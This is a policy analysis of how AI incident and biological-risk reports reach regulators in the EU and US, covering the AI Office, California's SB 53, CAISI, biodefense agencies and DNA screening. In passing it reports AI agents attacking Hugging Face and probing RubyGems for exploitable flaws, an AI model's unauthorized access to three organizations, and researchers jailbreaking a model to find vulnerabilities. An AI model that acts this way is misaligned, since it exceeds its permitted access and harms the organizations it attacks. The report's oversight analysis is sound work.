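OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required it to. But Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. If he is right, officials learned of the attack no earlier than the public did, despite the reporting requirement.

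OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent security researchers had said that the company's agents targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May and looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the allegation. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

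Euractiv says the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report narrowly. A developer could do the same with a biological case, for instance by deciding that its model hadn't really contributed to an illness. Outsiders would be less likely to notice, because the record of a chatbot conversation may exist only at the company and on the user's device, whereas an attack on a software registry leaves traces on someone else's computers.

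The best evidence that officials examine what companies send them came in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office reviewed documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about two incidents and judged the documents insufficient. It then sent formal requests about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The incidents were the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three organizations.

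So someone at the AI Office read the documents and noticed that something was missing. But the subject was hacking, which the safety unit knows best, and noticing a gap in a toxicology test would take people with different expertise.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The New York Times noted that the law generally exempts tests done before a model's release. If that exemption is broad, a developer might not have to report an accident during a biological test of an unreleased model. This argument should apply less to Model Reports, because signatories have agreed to hand over their pre-release results once they put a model on the market.

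Outsiders will find it hard to check what the Office does with those results. Signatories publish only a summary of a Model Report, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may also remove details that could weaken their safeguards, and in biology these may be most of the important details.

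## Do reports in the United States reach health and biodefense agencies?

Some reports probably reach health and biodefense agencies, but no published law or agreement guarantees it. The federal government employs many of the specialists whom Cal OES and CAISI would want to consult, but they work in at least eight places. A 2024 presidential memorandum set out how several agencies should help judge biological test results. The public part of its replacement, issued in June 2026, contains no such instructions. The White House team that used to bring the agencies together shrank sharply in 2025. Developers have partly filled the gap by briefing agencies themselves.

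### Who knows what

The United States has never had one agency responsible for biosecurity, as the Washington Post pointed out in an August 2026 article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. Nor is there one main biosecurity law. According to the Congressional Research Service, oversight rests on a mixture of laws, guidance and self-governance. Someone who wanted a biological report evaluated would have to choose among these bodies:

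| Body | What it could do with a report | Published link to an AI office |
|---|---|---|
| Health department's preparedness office (ASPR) | Prepare vaccines, treatments and emergency supplies | None |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Ask hospitals and state health departments to look for cases | None |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory | Belongs to TRAINS, the testing taskforce that CAISI chairs |
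| FBI staff who handle weapons of mass destruction | Identify and investigate a suspicious user | None specific to AI and biology |
| Department of Homeland Security | Assess the threat and adjust systems that detect biological agents | Belongs to TRAINS |
| Pentagon | Judge whether research would be useful in a weapon | Belongs to TRAINS, and is designing a new reporting system |
| Intelligence agencies | Compare a user's name and employer with what they know about foreign weapons programs | Their director chairs the White House's AI task force |
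| Energy Department's national laboratories | Test a model with classified questions | Ten belong to TRAINS |

Most reports would need more than one agency. To evaluate the grant application that Anthropic blocked, for work on a mosquito-borne virus, officials would want an NIH virologist's opinion of the proposed changes and an intelligence analyst's opinion of the military institute. The CDC might want to know which symptoms to watch for. A trial showing high uplift would involve no suspect to investigate, so it would need a different group, probably NIH and the national laboratories.

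Some of these agencies have their own reasons to want the information. Officials in Homeland Security's science directorate said in September that emerging technologies were forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). They could learn from a developer's report what to prepare for.

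Vacancies may make it harder to find the right person to contact. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* names people in most of the top federal health jobs as of November 10, but lists the job of director of the CDC's Influenza Division as vacant. That director would have been an obvious person to call about one of Anthropic's five cases, which involved H5N1 influenza. The division still has other flu specialists, but an outsider would have to know who they were.

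### The written routes

National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, came closest to setting out a route for reports to reach health and biodefense agencies. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024), the Commerce Department was to be developers' main point of contact for voluntary, unclassified testing before release, including tests for biological risk. Homeland Security would supply information about threats, help interpret the results and advise other agencies on reducing the risk. The Energy Department would start a pilot program capable of running classified biological tests.

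Even this route largely left out the health department. Under the memorandum, the department was to help use AI for biosecurity, for example in developing medical countermeasures, but it had no stated role in interpreting test results. The agencies may never have built everything the memorandum described. A roadmap for classified testing was due in May 2025 and the Energy Department's pilot in July, both after President Trump took office.

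Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), went to 15 officials, including the secretaries of energy and homeland security and the director of the FBI, but not the secretaries of health or commerce. The public text does not mention biology.

The omission is less surprising because NSPM-11 is mainly about helping the military and intelligence agencies adopt AI. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-teaming and sharing threat intelligence, but the partnerships are meant to protect the companies' technology. A classified annex to NSPM-11 was also due within 90 days, and it could contain detailed instructions for handling biological reports that outsiders can't see.

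An executive order from the same month also focuses on cybersecurity, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Horizon, which runs a fellowship that places technical experts in federal offices, explains in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the order, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that was exceptionally good at biology but ordinary at hacking might not be covered.

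Most routes for biological reports are therefore voluntary. CAISI can consult other agencies through TRAINS, but no published rule requires it to pass on a worrying result or sets a deadline for doing so. SB 53 lets California officials send an incident report to the federal government, but no published federal rule specifies which agency would read it or requires anyone to reply. There is also no known agreement for the CDC, NIH or FBI to evaluate reports for a state AI office.

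Companies have the same problem. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) writes that for biological risks, "pre-established mechanisms for government-industry information sharing do not exist." She contrasts this with cybersecurity, where attacks are common and organizations already have ways to share at least unclassified information.

In an emergency, officials would still have people to call. The FBI has a weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinator in each field office, and state health departments regularly work with the CDC on outbreaks. Both routes would work for a tip about an imminent attack or a report of suspicious illness. They are much less suited to a finding that an unreleased model gives novices a fivefold uplift, because there is no suspect or illness to investigate.

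### When a state office asks for advice

Cal OES could probably send an incident report about a toxin to a specialist at Lawrence Livermore, in California, which is one of the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories. Horizon notes that the three have classified facilities and deep expertise in CBRN weapons, and that the national laboratories also work for outside clients. A company's report to a state would not normally be classified, but officials would first need to consider the risks to trade secrets and security that SB 53 lists.

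It might be harder for Cal OES to get a useful answer. If the laboratory's opinion drew on classified weapons knowledge, Cal OES would need someone with a clearance to receive it. Some state homeland security officials have clearances, which the federal government can sponsor. But the staff who handle AI filings may not have them, and new clearances can take months. New York's AI office may find this even harder, because a financial regulator has less reason than an emergency agency to employ people with clearances.

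A federal scientist could tell the state to take the report seriously without explaining why. That might persuade Cal OES to alert the governor, but it wouldn't help an official ask the developer better questions, and the official would have little evidence to show anyone who doubted the warning.

The state could also run into this problem without asking a classified question. A scientist might be allowed to say that a published method works but not that a government once tried it and failed. The state would then get an opinion based on only part of what the scientist knew, and might not realize it.

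### The White House team that shrank

When no agency is in charge, White House staff can decide who needs to see a report and bring those people together. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, describes doing this in 2023, after H5N1 influenza infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. Working with health officials, they compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from previous years, found no unexpected rise, and advised waiting.

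An AI biological risk report could easily be a similar fragment, such as a few alarming conversations with a user in another country. Someone would have to get data from one agency, a name check from another and a scientific opinion from a third, perhaps in one evening.

By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biosecurity, three former officials told the Post. They and a fourth former official said the team shrank rapidly after Trump returned to office. Three of the four said that at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. The officials described a changing group of replacements, including a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field. Two of the officials said the White House had closed a health security unit in the National Security Council. The Post reported that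 reorganizations had broken up parts of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats.

All four officials spoke anonymously, so readers can't check the count of 30 or know whom it included. But three of the four had worked for both Biden and Trump, which makes them harder to dismiss as Biden loyalists. When the Post asked, a White House official did not address the staffing changes but said that the administration had been developing policy for over a year and that its commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing."

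Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to advise the president on pandemics and "other biological threats that may impact national security," and to support coordination across the government, according to the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*. Those threats could include an AI-assisted attack. The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Think Global Health reported that all of them had left by the end of June 2025. Gerald Parker, who led the remaining biosecurity team at the National Security Council, resigned the following month.

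The office stayed empty for about a year, until the administration put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, in charge in July 2026. The administration also returned Rachel Idowu, a career CDC epidemiologist, to the National Security Council to work on biological response. Former officials told NOTUS that both were experienced but needed far more staff. The country was then dealing with several outbreaks, and the White House said it had borrowed Brenner from the health department to help with them. Neither official was likely to have much time for AI companies' reports.

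The administration told NOTUS that the White House councils for national security, homeland security and domestic policy were handling pandemic preparedness together. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* defends part of this approach, arguing that a separate pandemic office had separated pandemic work from the rest of biodefense and that a reorganization alone doesn't show that a country is less prepared. But it says the cuts left too few people, and it recommends that the national security adviser take charge of biodefense.

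That criticism is stronger than an objection to moving the work. A small team can coordinate well if the agencies know whom to call and the team isn't already busy with an outbreak. But responsibility is spread across three councils, and only two recently appointed specialists have been publicly identified, so an agency that receives an unusual AI report could reasonably be unsure where to send it.

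Paul Friedrichs, who led the pandemic office under Biden, told the Post on the record that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less well prepared, though he is not a neutral judge of what happened to his own office. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, and that the administration had proposed further cuts.

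The small staff has still produced policy. When the Post published its article, a replacement for Biden's rules on screening synthetic DNA orders was a year overdue. The White House released the replacement on November 5, according to the Congressional Research Service. It requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Most of its requirements apply to suppliers and their customers, so it doesn't give AI developers or state offices a new way to get a report to a biologist.

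### Developers brief the agencies themselves

OpenAI has taken information directly to the agencies. In summer 2025 its researchers determined that its models were close to what the company calls "high" capability in biology, the level at which a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The company briefed the administration and in July invited more than 50 government experts to its San Francisco headquarters. It has since worked on giving officials Rosalind, a version of GPT for biological defense.

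The Post, citing one unnamed person familiar with the meetings, reported that more briefings on biological risks followed in 2026 with the White House and about half a dozen agencies, which it didn't name. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the administration had "increasingly prioritized this important issue," but didn't mention the briefings in the quoted statement. The Post disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI.

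A briefing has advantages over a form sent to an emergency agency. A government virologist can question the people who tested the model, ask to see one of its answers and explain why it would fail in a laboratory. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that agencies also need to use advanced models themselves, and that developers need information about biological threats from the government to build good safeguards. People who meet at briefings may also exchange urgent information more easily later.

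In a voluntary briefing, the company chooses the date, the audience and what to show. The 2025 summit was about using OpenAI's systems for biological defense, so the company was partly presenting a product to possible customers. A government expert might have learned much more about how the models could speed up vaccine research than about where the safeguards had failed.

Separate briefings also make it hard to compare companies. If four developers each briefed six agencies, there would be 24 sets of conversations, and perhaps no one would hear them all. An official might not notice that two companies had measured uplift differently, or that a user banned by one had moved to another. Smaller developers, which may have no contacts in Washington, might not brief anyone.

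The briefings therefore make up for some of the weakness in the formal routes. They are a good way to teach agencies what models can do, probably better than anything CAISI could send in writing. But when a briefing covers a particular finding or user, it bypasses the formal routes, because as far as is known, officials don't have to keep a record, tell CAISI or follow up. State offices gain little from either the briefings or the formal routes. A biologist at NIH might already know about a problem that an official in Sacramento was struggling to understand, and neither would have any reason to contact the other.

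### New arrangements since August

According to the Post, Politico reported in August 2026 that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a top health department official. This could give the health department a role in AI security, which the June documents didn't. The cybersecurity office is an odd place to start, since its expertise is in hacking. Horizon said in June that the office had a few dozen staff and a large mandate, and that some of its AI specialists had recently left. The initiative's effectiveness would depend heavily on whether the health official could call on scientists at the CDC and NIH.

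The White House's AI task force may matter more. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If companies send tips about suspicious scientists through the reporting system that the Pentagon is designing, the tips would start out near people who can check them against intelligence, a big advantage over sending them to a state. But none of the task force's four leaders is a health official, so the CDC and NIH would have to rely on someone passing the information on.

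Even the government's cybersecurity agency was "nowhere to be seen" at the start of the project in early October, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. The task force may therefore not bring in every agency with relevant knowledge.

Gold reported that the task force agreed at its first official meeting, on October 15, to commission a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, with biosecurity as one of three subjects. Several technology and finance executives sit on the council, so the biosecurity part may depend heavily on which outside biologists the council consults. The task force has until February 12, 2027, 120 days after that meeting, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. By then it could decide which health agencies receive biological reports and whether state offices can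 ask those agencies for help.

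## What can a recipient do once it believes a report?

A recipient that believes a report can usually put pressure on the developer, but it can rarely do much about the danger. It might question the company, test the model, ask for a delay, restrict the model or seek a fine. Health and security agencies hold most of the tools for acting on the threat, such as criminal investigations and vaccines. Cal OES is a partial exception among recipients because it can also send emergency help.

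Pressure on a developer protects people only if the danger depends on that developer's model. According to the Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI said in July that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, didn't appear to have the kinds of protections that American companies build into theirs. No recipient can recall a copy that someone has already saved. To stop people who use such models, a government has to make the later stages of an attack harder, for example by having DNA suppliers check their orders and customers.

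### Powers over developers

California can fine a large developer for breaking SB 53, but not for building a dangerous model. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer is liable if it fails to publish or file a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids, or departs from its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the officials who read the reports can't impose one. The section sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

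Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before they passed the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The smallest company that counts as large has just over $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is about 0.2% of that.

The state's best way to act against a dangerous model is probably to enforce the company's own framework. If a company promised stronger safeguards for any model that gave novices a large uplift, and then released one without them, the attorney general could sue. But the company decides what to promise, and it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a release, so the emergency shutdown power in the governor's November recommendations would be a large change.

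New York's fines will also be for breaking rules rather than for a model being dangerous, and they will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

CAISI can't compel a company to do anything. In Executive Order 14409, which called for the voluntary testing framework in June 2026, President Trump specified that the section on testing doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or advance clearance of new models. But the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, can impose export controls and did so later that month.

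The European Commission has much stronger powers, which it gained on August 2, 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself if a company's answers were inadequate or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern," Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores such a request, refuses access to its model or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

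The Commission can therefore act on a danger that a company has reported honestly. So far it is known mainly for sending requests for information. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed hacking incidents. Those cases may show how willing the Commission is to do more than request information, but not how well it would judge a biological result.

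### One result in three places

Suppose the hypothetical developer whose trial found a fivefold uplift decided to release the model in the United States and Europe anyway.

| | California (Cal OES) | Commerce Department (CAISI) | European Union (AI Office) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer file the result? | Not as an incident. It might appear in a confidential summary if it affects internal-use risk | No | Yes, in the Model Report, if the developer signed the Code of Practice |
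| Who must read it? | Nobody, because the duty to review covers only incident reports | Nobody | Nobody has to read it before the release |
| Whom can officials tell? | The law gives no express permission to pass on a summary | Other federal agencies, but no published rule requires it | National regulators, and probably health and police agencies, within confidentiality rules |
| What can they order? | Nothing because of the danger alone. The attorney general can seek a fine if the company broke the law or its framework | CAISI can order nothing. The department could try export controls | More information, access for an evaluation, new safeguards, or restriction or recall of the model |

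In California, the company could lawfully release the model if it published an honest summary and followed its framework, even if an employee had warned the attorney general.

CAISI might understand the result better than anyone in Sacramento, but the decision to restrict the model would belong to people above it.

The Commission could take the strongest action of any recipient, but it would first have to substantiate the concern. The developer might object that the trial was small, that its tasks were only stand-ins for dangerous work, or that the filters, which were off during the trial, would stop a real user. The Commission would have to answer each objection, and without staff who have the expertise to do so, it might never be sure enough of the evidence to use its power to recall a model.

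None of the three offices could use these laws to make a DNA supplier refuse an order or a hospital look for cases. Even if the Commission issued its strongest order, similar models from other companies would remain on the market.

### How the US government stopped a model

In the clearest American example of officials acting on a finding about a model, the concern was hacking. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for cyber defense. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

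According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials gave no details of their concern in the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but CAISI could have checked it quickly by giving the same models the same task.

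The Commerce Department formally made the decision. According to Transformer, Politico listed the national cyber director, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, the official in charge of export controls and three White House aides among the officials involved in the discussions. None of them held a health or science post. CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the models had gone offline. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

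Technical work mattered more to how the episode ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, CAISI's assessment gives little support to the original order. The government restored access to Mythos for some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

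OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in response to a government request, not an order. The White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. On June 26, OpenAI gave access to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

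CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release the model publicly two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop*, 2026), but a White House official replied that no such permission was "required or granted." The official may be right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models in an afternoon, so it had good reason to take a request seriously. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default.

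The two cases show that the US government can stop or slow a release within days, without a new law or an incident report from the developer. Officials who believed a biological report might try the same tools. The Commerce Department already controls exports of some pathogens and laboratory equipment, so it could plausibly cite a biological reason for restricting a model.

Export controls would be poorly suited to a biological danger, though. The June order covered foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were which. A company that could verify nationality might have kept serving an American who wanted to make a pathogen.

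The evidence would also be harder to check. A tester can see within hours whether five other models find the same software flaw. Finding out whether a model gives novices a fivefold uplift in the laboratory could take a year, and officials would have to decide long before then. They might restrict a model because of one alarming transcript, or wait for proof until it was too late to act.

Neither case shows that officials would react as strongly to a biological risk. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 had also improved at biological analysis, but the reported discussions of the delay focused on security and Mythos-like capability. Hacking had already alarmed the people with the most influence. Someone would need to explain a biological finding to them, and the White House had few people left who could do so.

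### Deciding in advance what should prompt action

Anthropic wrote after the episode that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose to score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion.

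The scale was written for hacking, but officials could adapt it to biology, where the first measure would be close to uplift. They would still need to check the scores themselves, since a company has an incentive to rate its own problems as minor.

Panjabi, the former White House biosecurity official, argues more broadly for agreeing on triggers before an emergency. In the Cambodian influenza case, Panjabi argues, the sign officials had agreed on beforehand guarded against both dismissing a real emergency and escalating a false one. Panjabi thinks nobody has agreed on such triggers for AI and biology. When Bill Gates warned in September that AI had crossed a threshold in its ability to help with a biological attack, Panjabi thinks nothing followed because nobody had decided how to respond to such a warning.

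Panjabi proposes three triggers and pairs each with a measure:

| Trigger | Measure | Would the fivefold result set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgment | Independent red-teaming before release | Probably |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools | No |
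| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA machines | Perhaps, since the trial used safe stand-in tasks |

The list is a useful start, but two of the measures mostly show whether a trigger has been met. Red-teaming could show that a model helps novices, and tracing could show where a sequence came from. Officials would still have to decide whether to delay the model, whom to warn and how quickly. The response was much clearer in the influenza case, because early signs of a pandemic would have led the government to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

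Triggers can go out of date. If officials had chosen a benchmark score as a trigger in early 2025, every leading model might exceed it by now, and officials would then have to restrict all of them or ignore their own rule. Panjabi's triggers should last longer because they are based on things people do, such as placing an order with a DNA supplier. But they are also vaguer, so two officials could look at the same trial and disagree about whether AI had "substantially reduced" the experience someone needed.

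Triggers could also lead officials to overreact. Anthropic argued that applying the Fable standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier model releases. A rule requiring action on any jailbreak would have that effect. But officials had no agreed trigger in June, so the episode supports choosing one carefully more than having none. In biology, much of the harm from a badly chosen trigger would fall on scientists. Researchers complained that the biological safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful model were too strict, and the company loosened them in August.

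A badly chosen trigger might also fail to prompt action when it should. If officials had agreed to act only on a statistically significant result, a trial like Active Site's would probably not have led them to act even if the odds of success had really doubled. Companies might run fewer trials if they knew a bad result would automatically delay a model.

These problems are good reasons to use more than one trigger and to revise them often. Officials could be required to question the developer and commission a test on weak evidence, but they would need stronger evidence to restrict the model. They would still have to use judgment, but they would no longer have to invent a standard during an emergency.

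### A known measure that waited

Agreeing on a trigger does little good if the response isn't ready. One of the most obvious responses to a report of high uplift is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which means that a supplier checks the sequence and the customer before filling the order. Screening can stop someone from getting dangerous material whichever AI model they used.

The Biden administration's science office, OSTP, published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. Federal agencies were to require the researchers they fund to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed it. President Trump ordered a revised version by August 2025. The White House released it 15 months late, on November 5, 2026, and it won't take full effect until October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*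 from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

The new policy is stronger. NIST will verify the screening software and try to defeat it, whereas the government used to rely largely on suppliers' assurances. The software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory will generally have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. Researchers who break the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

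The White House told the Post that the earlier policy was inadequate and technically limited, and the criticism had merit. Microsoft researchers had used AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing screening missed, and then helped fix the gaps. But the administration could have improved the rules in stages. Instead, it cast doubt on the old policy long before it had a replacement, while AI companies were reporting growing biological abilities in their models.

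Mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis has been delayed despite broad support. Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes an unusual combination of bipartisan concern about national security and industry support for binding rules. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* reports that AI skeptics, safety organizations, leading life scientists and the heads of major AI labs back stronger screening. Hopkins names congressional gridlock and limits on agencies' jurisdiction among the obstacles.

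The November policy still applies only as a condition of federal research money, so private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals don't have to buy from a certified supplier. A supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening, and NTI notes that responsible firms therefore have to compete with firms that don't screen. A future president could also rewrite the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on funding.

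NIST could help connect the two kinds of response because it houses CAISI and will maintain the list of sequences that screeners look for. If a CAISI tester found that a model could help someone design a dangerous sequence, the colleagues at NIST who decide what suppliers must catch could use the finding to improve screening, even if nobody restricted the model.

But they could not make every supplier use the improved screening. NTI wants Congress to extend the requirement to all suppliers, and both chambers have bipartisan bills that would move toward this. Panjabi wrote in October that the Senate bill had not moved since January. NTI now hopes for a law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Once it passed, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to write the rules.

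## Do reports that nobody acts on still do any good?

An unread report can do some good, but mostly inside the company that wrote it or after something has gone wrong. The duty to file may lead a developer to look for a danger and fix it. Otherwise, a report prevents harm only if someone uses it. Banks, medical-device makers, pilots and laboratories have sent the US government similar reports for decades, and their experience shows which kinds of reporting system help agencies learn from the reports they receive.

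### The case against unread reports

Suppose a developer tells Cal OES, in a confidential summary, that a model it uses internally greatly helps novices make biological weapons. Nobody reads the summary, and a year later an employee uses the model to make one. The company can truthfully say that it told the government and heard no objection, and the state can say that it required a report and received it on time, but neither did anything to stop the employee.

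Filing also makes it less clear who is responsible for dealing with the danger. The company was plainly responsible before it filed, but afterwards it shares the problem with an agency that may not realize this. An engineer with doubts about the model might take the agency's lack of response for approval.

Unread reports can also do harm by creating the appearance of supervision. Lawmakers who see a working portal and a yearly count of reports may conclude that an agency is reviewing them, and drop plans for a stronger rule. In that case, unread reports would be worse than no reports, because without them the lack of oversight would be obvious.

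Filing reports also takes work. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, found that 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion to comply with money-laundering rules. AI companies have few people who can assess biological risk, and writing reports for an office with no biologist leaves them less time to work on safeguards.

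Each filing also creates another copy of sensitive information. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* noted that in 2020 journalists published details of bank reports leaked from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). From January, a large developer will have to send summaries of much the same risks to three states. A summary that described how a model's biological safeguards had failed would be useful to a thief even if no official had read it.

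### The case for them

A developer can't honestly summarize a risk it has never assessed. To write the filing, someone has to choose tests, look at the results and commit to a written conclusion that colleagues can dispute. Companies don't reliably do this kind of work unprompted. Rishi Bommasani's group at Stanford found that only three of the 13 companies it studied regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters.

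Once a company files its assessment, a false statement in it can lead to a fine. If something goes wrong, investigators will also have a dated record of what the company knew.

That record could embarrass officials too, which is the best answer to the complaint that filings only shift blame. Officials who might one day have to explain to a legislative inquiry why nobody acted on a warning have a reason to read the filings now. But the public can't request these filings, so an agency could go years without anyone asking why it didn't act. The prospect of an inquiry might even discourage officials from reading them, because an official with no power to act on a warning may feel safer not having read it.

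Defenders can also argue that receiving reports helps an agency gain the staff and skill to evaluate them. An agency can't easily justify hiring a toxicologist before it has any reports to review. Once some arrive, it can show the budget committee a workload, and the people who handle the reports learn what to ask for next time.

Some of these benefits depend on a reader much more than others:

| Benefit | What happens to it if nobody reads the filing |
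|---|---|
| The developer assesses the risk and writes it down | It survives at first, but may fade once the company realizes that a vague filing gets the same response as a careful one |
| False statements become punishable | It survives on paper, but an employee or a lawsuit would have to expose the lie |
| A record exists for later inquiries | It survives, but helps only after the harm |
| Staff and skill follow | Most of it disappears. A count of filings can support a budget request, but nobody learns from an unopened one |

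Only the developer's own assessment could prevent an attack without any effort from the government. Banking shows one way to keep companies doing these assessments properly. Federal examiners routinely check whether banks follow the reporting rules, whether or not anyone acts on a particular report. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year. SB 53 has no comparable checks, but the independent audits that Illinois will require could do a similar job.

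### Reports that pile up

Banks and other financial companies filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, which describe transactions that might involve a crime, in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Among the banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports they filed in 2017.

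The institute considers the current rules outdated, but the figure leaves out much of what investigators do with the reports, because they can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. Officials ran 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in 2025. About 12% of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service opened that year began with a filing, and in nearly 89% the main subject appeared in at least one. These are FinCEN's figures, and a filing can mention a suspect without helping to catch them. Still, GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% had used such reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

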